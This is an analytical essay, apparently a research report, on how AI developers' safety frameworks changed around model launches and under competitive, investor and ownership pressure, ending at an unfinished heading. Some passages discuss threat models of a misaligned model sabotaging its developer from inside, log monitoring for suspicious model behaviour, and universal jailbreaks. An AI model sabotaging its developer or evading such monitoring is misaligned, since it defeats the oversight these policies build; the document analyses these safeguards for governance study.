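Five of the eight revisions came eight days or less before a launch. If each revision had a 12.5% chance of falling in that window, we would expect one to do so. If the gaps between revisions and launches were also independent of each other, five or more would fall in the window by chance about once in 800 tries.

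That figure makes the pattern look stronger than it is. Two pairs of revisions share a launch, so the gaps aren't independent, and the eight-day cut-off comes from one of the cases that made people suspicious. The count also depends on what qualifies as a major launch. Gemini 2.0 Pro was an experimental release. If it is excluded and only Gemini 2.5 Pro, released seven weeks later, counts, the total falls to four out of eight, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time. Anthropic also issued three more versions of its policy between late April and July 2026. If none of them came that close to a launch, the total would be four out of 11, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time. And if the companies launch something major every 30 days instead of every 60, even four out of eight would happen by chance about 9% of the time. Revisions probably do cluster before launches, but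 eight dates are too few to show how strongly.

Anyone who hears only about the striking cases will overestimate the pattern, because few people would write about a revision that came 57 days before a launch. The 1.7% chance that a particular revision comes within a day of a launch overstates the evidence against OpenAI, since the chance that at least one of eight revisions does so is 12.5%. The chance that at least one comes within eight days is about 66%.

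Some changes also cluster around launches for an innocent reason. A developer tests a new model against the framework in force and publishes the results with the launch, so it has reason to finish a pending revision first.

Three of the five revisions made close to a model launch mostly didn't change rules that the coming model would trigger. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed under Anthropic's lower safety standard, so Anthropic's newly rewritten ASL-3 rules did not apply to it. DeepMind's February 2025 revision mainly added to its framework, for example by recommending security levels for its thresholds. Extra recommendations don't make a model easier to launch, and an international AI summit in Paris the following week explains the date at least as well as a launch does. OpenAI judged o3 to be below High in all three tracked risks, so its new rules for High models didn't determine whether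 it could release o3, although the revision did mean it no longer had to give o3 a persuasion rating. The other two revisions, RSP v2.2 and v3.1, changed rules that mattered for the next model.

### RSP v2.2 and the first ASL-3 model

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote in its RSP so that its ASL-3 security standard no longer had to stop any sophisticated insider or any insider working for a foreign state. On 22 May it released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for the first time.

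Anthropic gave its reasons in the change log, reprinted in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It argued that neither of the dangers behind the standard called for protection against these people. The first danger was that a model would help people with basic training make biological, chemical or similar weapons. Anthropic thought this depended on large numbers of people using the model without its safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of request, than through theft. It added that few employees would be able to steal the model, so they did not affect the risk much. The second danger was that a model able to do a junior researcher's work would sabotage the company from inside, which securing the model's weights against theft does little to prevent.

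The argument about sabotage is sound. The argument about weapons is weaker, because a single employee who copied the weights could publish them, and large numbers of people could then run the model without safeguards. Jailbreaks may well be the more likely route, but the risk of theft isn't negligible. The best argument for Anthropic's position is that a skilled insider is one of the hardest attackers to stop, and the same effort might have prevented more harm if it had gone into preventing jailbreaks.

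The timing is harder to defend. None of these arguments were specific to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could have made them 44 days earlier in v2.1, which dealt with the same set of thresholds, but it made them just before it had to meet the standard. In explaining why protection against insiders was unnecessary, it did not say whether it already had that protection. If it did, the launch never depended on the amendment, but if it didn't, keeping the old text would probably have meant delaying Claude Opus 4 or breaking the policy.

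Mowshowitz accepts that developers must sometimes loosen their rules, but thinks they should need much better reasons when a pending event prompts the change. He wants them to make real sacrifices to honour a threshold, even if they now think it is mistaken. By that standard, Anthropic should have met the old rule for this launch or proposed the change early enough for outsiders to challenge it.

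The most cynical reading is harder to square with Anthropic's decision to activate ASL-3 as a precaution, before it had established that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold for weapons. A company that only wanted the easiest route to a launch could have argued that the model was still below the threshold. Staff also have to read every clause of a standard before certifying that they meet it, and they may have noticed that the footnote covered people nobody had meant to cover. That would explain the timing just as well as a deliberate loosening would. Anthropic would still need to explain why it had left the wider protection in the text until then.

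### A promise that was about to fall due

Counting days can also miss a connection with a launch. Anthropic issued version 2.1 of its framework 52 days before Claude Opus 4, an unremarkable gap. But in that version it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Claude Opus 4 was its first ASL-3 model, so without the change, Anthropic would have had to define the tests for the next level, ASL-4, by the time it developed that model.

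Anthropic's reason was that the commitment added needless complexity, since dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. In v2.1 it also did part of what the old commitment required by setting out which abilities would need more protection than ASL-3, including the ability to give serious help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme. But Anthropic no longer had to say in advance how it would test for these abilities, and outsiders could have used those tests to check its later findings.

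So v2.1 fits the launch explanation better than its date suggests. It also fits the more ordinary explanation that a company that soon has to write the tests will discover whether the levels make sense.

### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic has changed its threshold for AI that automates AI research more often than any other part of its policy. In v2.1, it split the threshold in two. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up the growth in effective compute. If a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case", a document that identified the most pressing risks from a model with misaligned goals and explained how the company had dealt with them.

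With Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic began to find it difficult to rule out that a model had crossed the lower threshold. It promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic published the report for Claude Opus 4.6, while maintaining that the model had not crossed the threshold. It thus did much of what a crossing would have required without declaring one. This was a cautious way to handle an unclear rule, and it involved some work that the rule did not strictly require.

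Two weeks later, in v3.0, Anthropic replaced the pair with a single threshold for AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. It dropped the test based on entry-level work, the question it had found hardest to answer. Anthropic still had to report on the risk of sabotage under the separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.

The new threshold was no easier to apply. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February, and did not think it adequately supported the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few people and too few answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could replace researchers. METR still agreed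 that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because of evidence that emerged after the model's release.

Anthropic's next two changes, in v3.1 and v3.4, dealt with this question of speed. The v3.4 change took effect a week before the cut-off date for the August Risk Report, so Anthropic was assessing itself against a definition it had just adopted.

Anthropic found that its models had not crossed the threshold, because its leading indicators suggested that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe but considered it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR had seen a private version of the report and calculated that Anthropic's figures implied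 a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

At 1.97 times the baseline, small differences in wording can decide the result. Under v3.4, progress counts as a doubling only if it is twice both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen, so the higher baseline sets the bar. If that baseline had been 1.5% lower, the same progress would have counted as a doubling. Anthropic added the second baseline in July, which could have changed the result, but only the company's private figures would show whether it did.

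### November 2026: Anthropic meets the threshold

Anthropic's position changed within three months of the August report. In the 26 October prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. In an amended version on 2 November, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Three days later, METR published an investigation for which Anthropic had supplied internal data over about 11 weeks and allowed interviews with staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and believed AI itself was responsible for much of the increase. The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic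 in October 2026* (2026) omits a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the ground that it could help other developers speed up.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the redacted evidence. She also estimated how much AI must be helping individual researchers if it has doubled the overall pace. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power, so if AI speeds up only the improvement of algorithms, they have to improve roughly two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.

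Better algorithms depend on computing power for experiments as well as researchers' labour. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, which means labour speeds up by a factor of four to nine. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the current factor at about ten, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

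In v3.1, Anthropic chose to measure progress rather than researchers' productivity. That choice mattered because, if Cotra's estimate is roughly right, doubling progress takes about five times as much help from AI as doubling productivity.

On 10 November, Anthropic amended its filing again to say it had determined that "we have met this threshold" and was still working out what followed from that. It said it based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Press accounts of this step differed and were less clear than the filing. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), for instance, summarises a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy.

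The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because v3.4 counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. Zinner defends counting expected doublings because an acceleration shows up in benchmark scores only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waited for the scores would make its safety decisions late. The drawback is that outsiders have to trust forecasts they can't see. Anthropic didn't identify the models it had in mind, or say how much acceleration it expected or when.

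The consequences of crossing the threshold are also not entirely definite. Under v3.4, Anthropic plans ambitious research on security, complete logs of its critical AI development work, and AI systems that search those logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans to publish its progress in Risk Reports that at least one outside expert reviews. But the detailed rules on outside review apply to Risk Reports that cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Anthropic made its determination about its expected progress without naming such a model, so it is unclear whether those rules already apply.

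### Permission to launch, or rules that needed detail?

Version 2.2 is the amendment most likely to have cleared the way for a launch. In it, Anthropic loosened a safeguard that its next model required. Anthropic could have given its reasons for the change earlier, and it would have faced a difficult choice if it could not meet the old standard.

That explanation works much less well for the research threshold. Since v3.0, Anthropic's policy has not required the company to stop when a model crosses this threshold, so it did not need to move the threshold in April to announce Mythos. Anthropic still had reasons to prefer a higher threshold, because crossing it brings additional security work, more scrutiny and awkward headlines, but those reasons don't tie the change to a particular launch.

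A pre-launch review could explain the timing of v3.1. Anthropic was about to publish a system card in which it would have to state whether Mythos had crossed the threshold, and it could not do that well while the threshold had two meanings. But Anthropic credits readers of v3.0 with spotting the ambiguity, and they could have done so even if no launch had been planned.

The frequency of the changes suggests that how close models were to the threshold mattered more than launches did. Anthropic added the threshold in October 2024 and changed it once in the next 16 months, then three times between 24 February and 8 July 2026. A phrase like "dramatic acceleration" is precise enough while no model can do a junior researcher's job, but once the measured acceleration is close to a factor of two, the company has to decide what it is measuring and against which baseline.

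This explains why Anthropic had to make choices, but not why it raised the threshold in both v3.1 and v3.4. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, Mowshowitz expects any frontier developer to modify the threshold or find some other way to ignore the crossing. He also expects developers to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold.

The July rewrite fits his prediction, but the November filing does not. Anthropic could have redefined the threshold again or waited for proof from its current models, but it declared that it had met the threshold. By then, admitting a crossing had milder consequences for the company than it would have had under the old policy, which could have required a pause. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it strong legal reasons not to understate its risks.

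## How far do competition and revenue explain the changes?

Safeguards take time and computing power, and they sometimes drive customers away. A filter that wrongly blocks paying customers would lose money even for a monopolist. A developer with competitors also risks a rival selling a similar model while it holds its own back to make it safer. Anthropic concedes in its policy that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

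### Why loosening can pay

Suppose two companies each choose between strict and loose safeguards. The numbers show how good each outcome is for the company making the choice, and its rival faces the same numbers.

| | Rival stays strict | Rival loosens |
|---|---|---|
| Company stays strict | 3 | 0 |
| Company loosens | 4 | 1 |

If the rival stays strict, the company gets 4 by loosening and 3 by staying strict. If the rival loosens, the company gets 1 by loosening too and 0 by staying strict. Loosening is therefore better for the company either way. The same is true for the rival, so both loosen and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had stayed strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a simple case of a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off.

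A company can therefore sincerely want strict rules for the whole industry and still loosen its own.

The problem is less severe if the companies expect to face the same choice again with each new model. Suppose each stays strict until the other loosens, and then loosens for good. A company that loosens first gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round. If it weights each round at a fraction d of the one before, its later losses add up to 2d/(1 − d). These losses outweigh the gain if d is above a third, and most companies give next year more weight than that.

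But this assumes the rival notices immediately. If the rival takes four rounds to notice, d has to be above about 0.76. A company that expects the next model or two to decide the race may also give later rounds almost no weight.

Verification helps companies notice sooner when a rival becomes less strict. It also lets a company promise to stay strict only while its rival does, without relying on the rival's word. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt dangerous AI research. They make verification central to it because the parties don't trust each other.

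A law can change the payoffs directly. A fine of 2 for loosening reduces the 4 to 2 and the 1 to −1, so staying strict is better whatever the rival does. Any fine above 1 would be enough. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a roughly similar law that would block companies from training or deploying models beyond certain thresholds unless safety improves to match.

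The numbers in the table are assumptions. If loose safeguards led to a disaster that ruined the company responsible, loosening might be worth much less than 4.

### Clauses about competitors

Some developers have written this problem into their frameworks, in clauses that tie their own safeguards to what rivals do.

Since April 2025, OpenAI has allowed itself to lower its safeguards in a risk area if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

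Goldman and Kahn reported harsh reactions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said competitive pressure was what really governed the company's decisions. The article quoted OpenAI's statement that it might adjust its requirements, but not the next sentence of the announcement, which listed the conditions for doing so.

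Those conditions limit how far OpenAI could lower its safeguards. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI is at 8 when a rival releases a dangerous model at 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 but no lower. If the rival then fell to 1, OpenAI could drop to 2. OpenAI would always have stronger safeguards than the laxest developer, but its minimum would fall whenever that developer weakened its own. The condition about overall risk might stop OpenAI sooner, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met, and several developers could each truthfully say that they were adding little risk while the total kept growing.

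OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause as of early December 2026. It was still applying the 2025 framework when it released Astra, and it based its case on Astra's own safeguards.

A less prominent passage of the framework may matter more than the competitor clause. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models past the same threshold and the safeguards on those models. OpenAI attached none of the clause's conditions to this step, so a rival's weak safeguards could change the outcome of an ordinary release decision without any announcement.

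DeepMind has changed its wording twice. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on" whether others adopted similar ones, which made the whole framework conditional. In the announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) called security a "collective-action problem", because one company's protection against theft is worth much less to society if a thief can steal a similar model from another company. For models that could fully automate AI research, DeepMind recommended very strong security but stressed that the whole field had to adopt it.

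By September 2025, Google DeepMind had removed the "may depend" wording from its *Frontier Safety Framework*, though it still wrote that such safeguards would protect society only if all relevant developers provided them. The April 2026 version includes rivals' practices in its rules for accepting risk. If similarly capable public models have few safeguards against misuse, DeepMind can count this as a reason to think its own release adds little risk. It can also accept security that matches what others apply to similar models, even if this is below the level it recommends.

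DeepMind's current rules don't require it to announce that it has relied on a rival's standards, or to keep its own standards higher than the rival's. Although DeepMind removed the most alarming sentence from its framework, its rules are more permissive on this point than OpenAI's competitor clause.

Anthropic has three commitments about competitors in Appendix A of its policy. The first two apply only to models that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

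- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall safety, and delay as needed to do so.
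- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

None of these covers the case in which Anthropic has close rivals and at least one of them is careless, which is where the two-company example suggests the temptation not to pause is strongest. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix leaves out, but it doesn't promise to.

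If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and defends its decision to continue partly by pointing to the risk others already pose, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' in its Risk Report. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public. If this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report, which normally needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. This is more open than DeepMind's approach, but it doesn't require Anthropic's safeguards to be better than anyone else's.

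| Framework | If a rival is laxer | If rivals are stricter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May lower safeguards, but must announce it and stay above the rival | No duty to match |
| Anthropic, v3.4 | May continue despite high risk, with a published analysis and extra approval | Must match if all relevant rivals are strict; must make an effort to copy better safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | May treat its own added risk as lower, and may match others' security | No duty to match |

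Competition best explains these clauses, since they are about what rivals do. But the companies seem to have been preparing for a problem more than responding to one. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and less careful developers take over, "has not yet arisen".

The clauses are also a small part of what the companies changed, and competition explains much of the rest less well. It is consistent with OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework, since Anthropic wasn't tracking that risk either, but not with DeepMind's later addition of manipulation, because OpenAI had already shown that a leading developer could leave such a risk out.

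### Shorter tests at OpenAI

Competition can also weaken safety work without any change to a framework. On 11 April 2025, four days before OpenAI published the new version of its framework, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* recounts that testers had spent six months on GPT-4, while some now had less than a week. One current tester called the change "reckless" and thought the company should be getting more cautious. The newspaper's eight sources, all familiar with the matter, described tests that were less thorough and had fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

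All of these accounts summarise the same article, so they don't confirm one another. Still, the article has eight sources, which is a fair number, and at least one had direct experience of the tests.

Shorter tests aren't necessarily worse, because the automated evaluations OpenAI was moving to can do in hours what once took experts weeks. But if automation alone explained the shorter tests, the testers should have had less reason to complain about resources. Their complaint suggests that launch schedules were at least part of the cause. If so, OpenAI may have begun emphasizing automated tests partly to cope with those schedules.

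When Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, asked OpenAI about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had published that document after the tests, so it couldn't show how much time the testers had been given. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so siloed that "I could never really tell what we had promised". If so, many of OpenAI's staff couldn't have judged whether the shorter tests broke a commitment.

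### Anthropic's delays

The strongest evidence against explaining the changes by competition alone is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to limit Mythos Preview to selected partners, giving up sales to everyone else. Its policy didn't require this. A restricted release has some commercial benefit because it draws attention to how powerful the model is, but that is unlikely to make up for the lost sales.

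In November, Anthropic went further and postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive presents the delay as one of several voluntary steps towards the laws he proposes. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei wrote that no incident or suspected incident prompted the decision.

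Amodei called the delay very substantial because leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If a few months means three, Anthropic risked losing almost half of a typical lead.

*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) lists other steps that slow the company down. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, which pushed back some launches. It is moving more than 100 technical staff, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, to alignment, security and safeguards. It also won't use a new frontier model for research on improving later models until 14 days after training it. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) argued that this made the announcement more than a delay. The staff moves are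 particularly hard to dismiss as publicity, because people working on safeguards aren't building the next model.

The six-week delay postpones dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. The AI Futures Project is a non-profit research group that wants to slow the development of superintelligence (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The median estimate from its model is that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two to three days later, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). A likely reason for the small effect is that Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the January run can start with better methods than a November run would have had.

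The 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic continued it while AI took over AI research. The group estimates that the wait would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

These estimates are about the benefit to the public, while the evidence of a company's motives is what it thought it was giving up. But the estimates are also relevant to what Anthropic gives up. If research continues, Anthropic probably loses less than six weeks of progress, which is a smaller sacrifice than Amodei's comparison with the gap between companies implies.

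Anthropic may also have had strategic reasons. In the same essay, Amodei asks Congress to impose a speed limit on the whole industry, and the request is more credible from a company that has slowed down first. Such a limit would also suit a company near the front by making it harder for others to catch up. Anthropic made the announcement eleven days after its stock market debut, when it had new shareholders to consider.

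As far as outsiders can tell, Appendix A didn't require the delay. Its first commitment applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. Amodei's own estimate of the gaps between companies is evidence against that, as is Google DeepMind's statement a day earlier, reported by Constantin, that self-improvement was responsible for the latest leap in its Gemini models. The second commitment applies only if there is strong evidence that every relevant competitor has catastrophic risk under control. Such evidence would be surprising only months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

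Anthropic tightened its practice when neither its policy nor a rival forced it to, which is not what the two-company example predicts. But it didn't write any of these steps into the RSP. Competition seems to have affected what Anthropic was willing to promise more than what it was willing to do. This matters to outsiders because Anthropic can end a voluntary delay without changing its policy or explaining itself.

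### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can also make companies safer. In what he calls the "Race to the Top", one company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and the market then pushes others to copy it.

Amodei's main example is hiring. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few candidates have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and rivals can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

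In the two-company example, this would change the payoffs. Suppose a company that loosens while its rival stays strict loses staff and customers worth 2, so that it gets 2 instead of 4. It would then do better by staying strict, which gets it 3, but only while the rival is strict. If the rival loosens, the company still gets 1 by loosening too and 0 by staying strict. It is then stable for both companies to be strict or for both to be loose, so this effect could preserve high standards but couldn't restore them once both had loosened. Restoring them would require a company to do better by being the only strict one than by staying loose. Enough recruits leaving a careless company for a careful one could have that effect.

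Amodei admits to a tension in the strategy, because a company has more influence on others when it is ahead, but getting ahead speeds up the race. *Was Anthropic that strategically incompetent*, a critical post, concludes that the plan has failed, and says that with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic gave up a commitment not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic clearly hasn't slowed its rivals. It might still have made them more careful than they would have been, though that is harder to test. The post also gives a reason not to blame Anthropic for the whole race, since xAI was founded before Anthropic released its first Claude model.

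Showing that a race to the top works would require examples of a rival adopting a practice after Anthropic did, when no law, government pledge or recent scandal was pushing it the same way. The practice should also have a downside for the rival, and the rival should keep it even when a launch is at stake. Evidence from the people who made the decision would help most, such as a recruiter's note that job candidates kept asking about the practice.

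The frameworks are the most obvious success. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and by March 2025 twelve developers had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI acknowledged that its new reports resembled Anthropic's, so at least some of the content spread between rivals. But governments were also asking for such policies, and publishing one commits a company to little if it can loosen the policy later.

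Outside evaluators who work inside a company are a more recent example. Amodei called for them in September 2026 and committed Anthropic to having them. On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own first phase, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The timing is consistent with OpenAI responding to Anthropic, and the practice carries real risks for a company, since outsiders may find and publish embarrassing things. However, the White House had called for similar steps across the industry, and OpenAI was facing an investigation over its own models' behaviour, so it might have brought in evaluators even if Anthropic had never mentioned them.

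The 14-day waiting period could be a clearer test, because Anthropic adopted it voluntarily and it slows the research that matters most in the race between developers. If OpenAI or Google DeepMind introduces a similar wait before a law or an incident forces it to, competition for staff and reputation will be a much more plausible cause.

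## Do investors, parent companies and compute partners shape the policies?

The companies that fund, own or supply an AI developer also have money at stake in its safety framework. If the developer delays a model, its shareholders wait longer for a return, and a cloud company may have built data centres for business that arrives late. These backers might therefore want looser rules, though they might want firmer ones if they fear a disaster would ruin their investment.

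Investors, parent companies and compute partners could influence the policies in several ways. Shareholders with enough votes can choose directors, who oversee the frameworks at both Anthropic and OpenAI. An investor can pay in instalments and make each one depend on a target. A supplier of chips or cloud computing can raise its prices or serve another customer first, and a parent company can instruct the developer directly. Selling shares to the public adds a different pressure, because the developer has to tell buyers about its risks and they can sue if it misleads them.

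Outsiders can see some forms of this influence much better than others. Company charters set out voting rights, which a company has to disclose when it goes public. Contracts with investors and suppliers are often confidential, and a parent company's instructions may leave no public trace.

### Developers with a parent company

Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns Google DeepMind outright. It could overrule DeepMind on the Frontier Safety Framework without needing a shareholder vote or a contract, so outsiders can't tell whether it has.

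The revisions to DeepMind's framework aren't clear evidence of Alphabet's influence. In 2025 DeepMind added manipulation to the risks it assesses its models for, and a parent company that only wanted faster launches would have had no reason to ask for that. Such a parent would have welcomed the April 2026 rule that lets DeepMind match its rivals' security. But competition explains that rule at least as well, because OpenAI and Anthropic also wrote rivals' behaviour into their frameworks and have no parent company.

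xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. SpaceX was also moving to raise money from ordinary investors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. A merger can offer a useful comparison of a policy before and after a change of owner. In this case it would show little, because Elon Musk already led both companies. If xAI loosened its framework now, the new parent might have wanted the change, or Musk might have wanted it anyway. A rule that made sense only for SpaceX's business would be better evidence.

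### OpenAI's restructuring

Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI and has long supplied it with computing power. That gives Microsoft the means to influence the Preparedness Framework, but there is no public evidence that it has done so.

The influence of two state governments on OpenAI's board is much better documented. In October 2025, OpenAI reached an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that allowed it to restructure and prepare to sell shares. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page that grades the company's compliance, explains that the original non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of a new for-profit company. The Foundation also had a year to appoint a director who didn't sit on the company's board. On 9 September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety. Even then, only two of the Foundation's 11 directors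 weren't also on the company's board.

The campaigners argue that the other directors have a conflict of interest, since they must put the Foundation's mission first while the company has strong incentives to increase investors' returns. The conflict is real, but we can't infer from it whether the directors will favor the mission or the returns. OpenAI had this structure in August 2026, when it held back its largest training run and announced that it would rewrite its framework.

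The agreement came six months after OpenAI's April 2025 revision, so its terms can't have caused it, though OpenAI may already have been thinking about future investors. Christiano became a director three weeks after OpenAI announced the rewrite, so he can't have prompted it in that role. He could still affect the result, because OpenAI had not published the new text by early December.

### Who can vote at Anthropic

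Anthropic had to disclose its voting structure in October 2026, when it published its S-1, the registration statement American companies file before first selling shares to the public. The company has five classes of shares, and the public can buy only Class A (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Financial stake |
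|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | At most 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | The seven co-founders, jointly | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

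Amazon and Google therefore can't vote to change the RSP or to elect directors who would change it. The board approves changes to the policy, the Trust elects most of the board, and the co-founders normally decide who fills the remaining seats. Public shareholders could decide a vote if most of the co-founders failed to agree, because the Class F share would then follow the split of the Class A votes.

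This protects the RSP from investors' votes, but the people in control still have reasons to care about the share price. Each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. Lichtenberg also reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so the seven co-founders together own roughly 10%. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which reduces what they personally stand to gain.

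*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post, argues that investors influence Anthropic's governance anyway, and that fundraising and competition drive its decisions more than its formal safety commitments do. The voting rules are evidence that investors can't simply give orders, but they don't count against the claim about fundraising, since executives who need money may act on what they expect investors to want.

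### Money and computing power at Anthropic

Amazon has committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic, and part of it depends on milestones, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, an article on the share-trading site Augment. The article doesn't specify the milestones. Revenue targets would indirectly reward Anthropic for releasing models quickly, but targets for how many of Amazon's chips it uses might have little to do with Anthropic's safety policy.

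*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic also has purchase commitments and leases of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. About $121.3 billion of this is for Google's cloud. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, so the total equals about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Unless Anthropic can cancel or postpone the payments, a long pause in releasing models would leave it with large bills and less revenue to pay them.

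A short delay is much easier to afford. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, reports that Anthropic has $131 billion in cash out of $141 billion raised. The company can also keep selling its existing models while it waits to train the next one.

The spending commitments therefore give Anthropic a strong reason not to promise an open-ended pause, but a much weaker reason to avoid a delay of a few weeks. This fits its behaviour in 2026. In February it dropped its promise to pause, and in November it voluntarily postponed a training run. However, the $895.4 billion includes deals signed as late as the autumn, so Anthropic may have made much of the commitment after it changed the policy.

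Google's interests are particularly hard to infer. It gains as a shareholder and supplier if Anthropic grows quickly, but as a rival it gains if Anthropic slows down. Even if outsiders learned that Google had pressed Anthropic over its policy, they couldn't assume that Google had asked for looser rules.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has to review major contracts, such as partnerships to deploy its models, for consistency with the Responsible Scaling Policy. This is meant to stop business deals from overriding the policy. But Anthropic may also remove material from a public Risk Report to meet contractual obligations to other companies, so partners can affect what the public learns about a model's risks, even if they have no say in its safeguards.

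If compute partners shaped the rules, their influence would probably be most visible in the rules on security, because the models run in the partners' data centres. Anthropic loosened its security rule on insiders in v2.2. In explaining the change, it referred to the few "employees" who might be able to steal a model, but didn't say whether it was also thinking of its cloud suppliers' staff. A supplier that would have struggled to meet the old standard might have welcomed the change. But this is a guess based on the subject of the rule, and Anthropic's own difficulty in meeting the standard would explain the change just as well.

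### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and version 3.2

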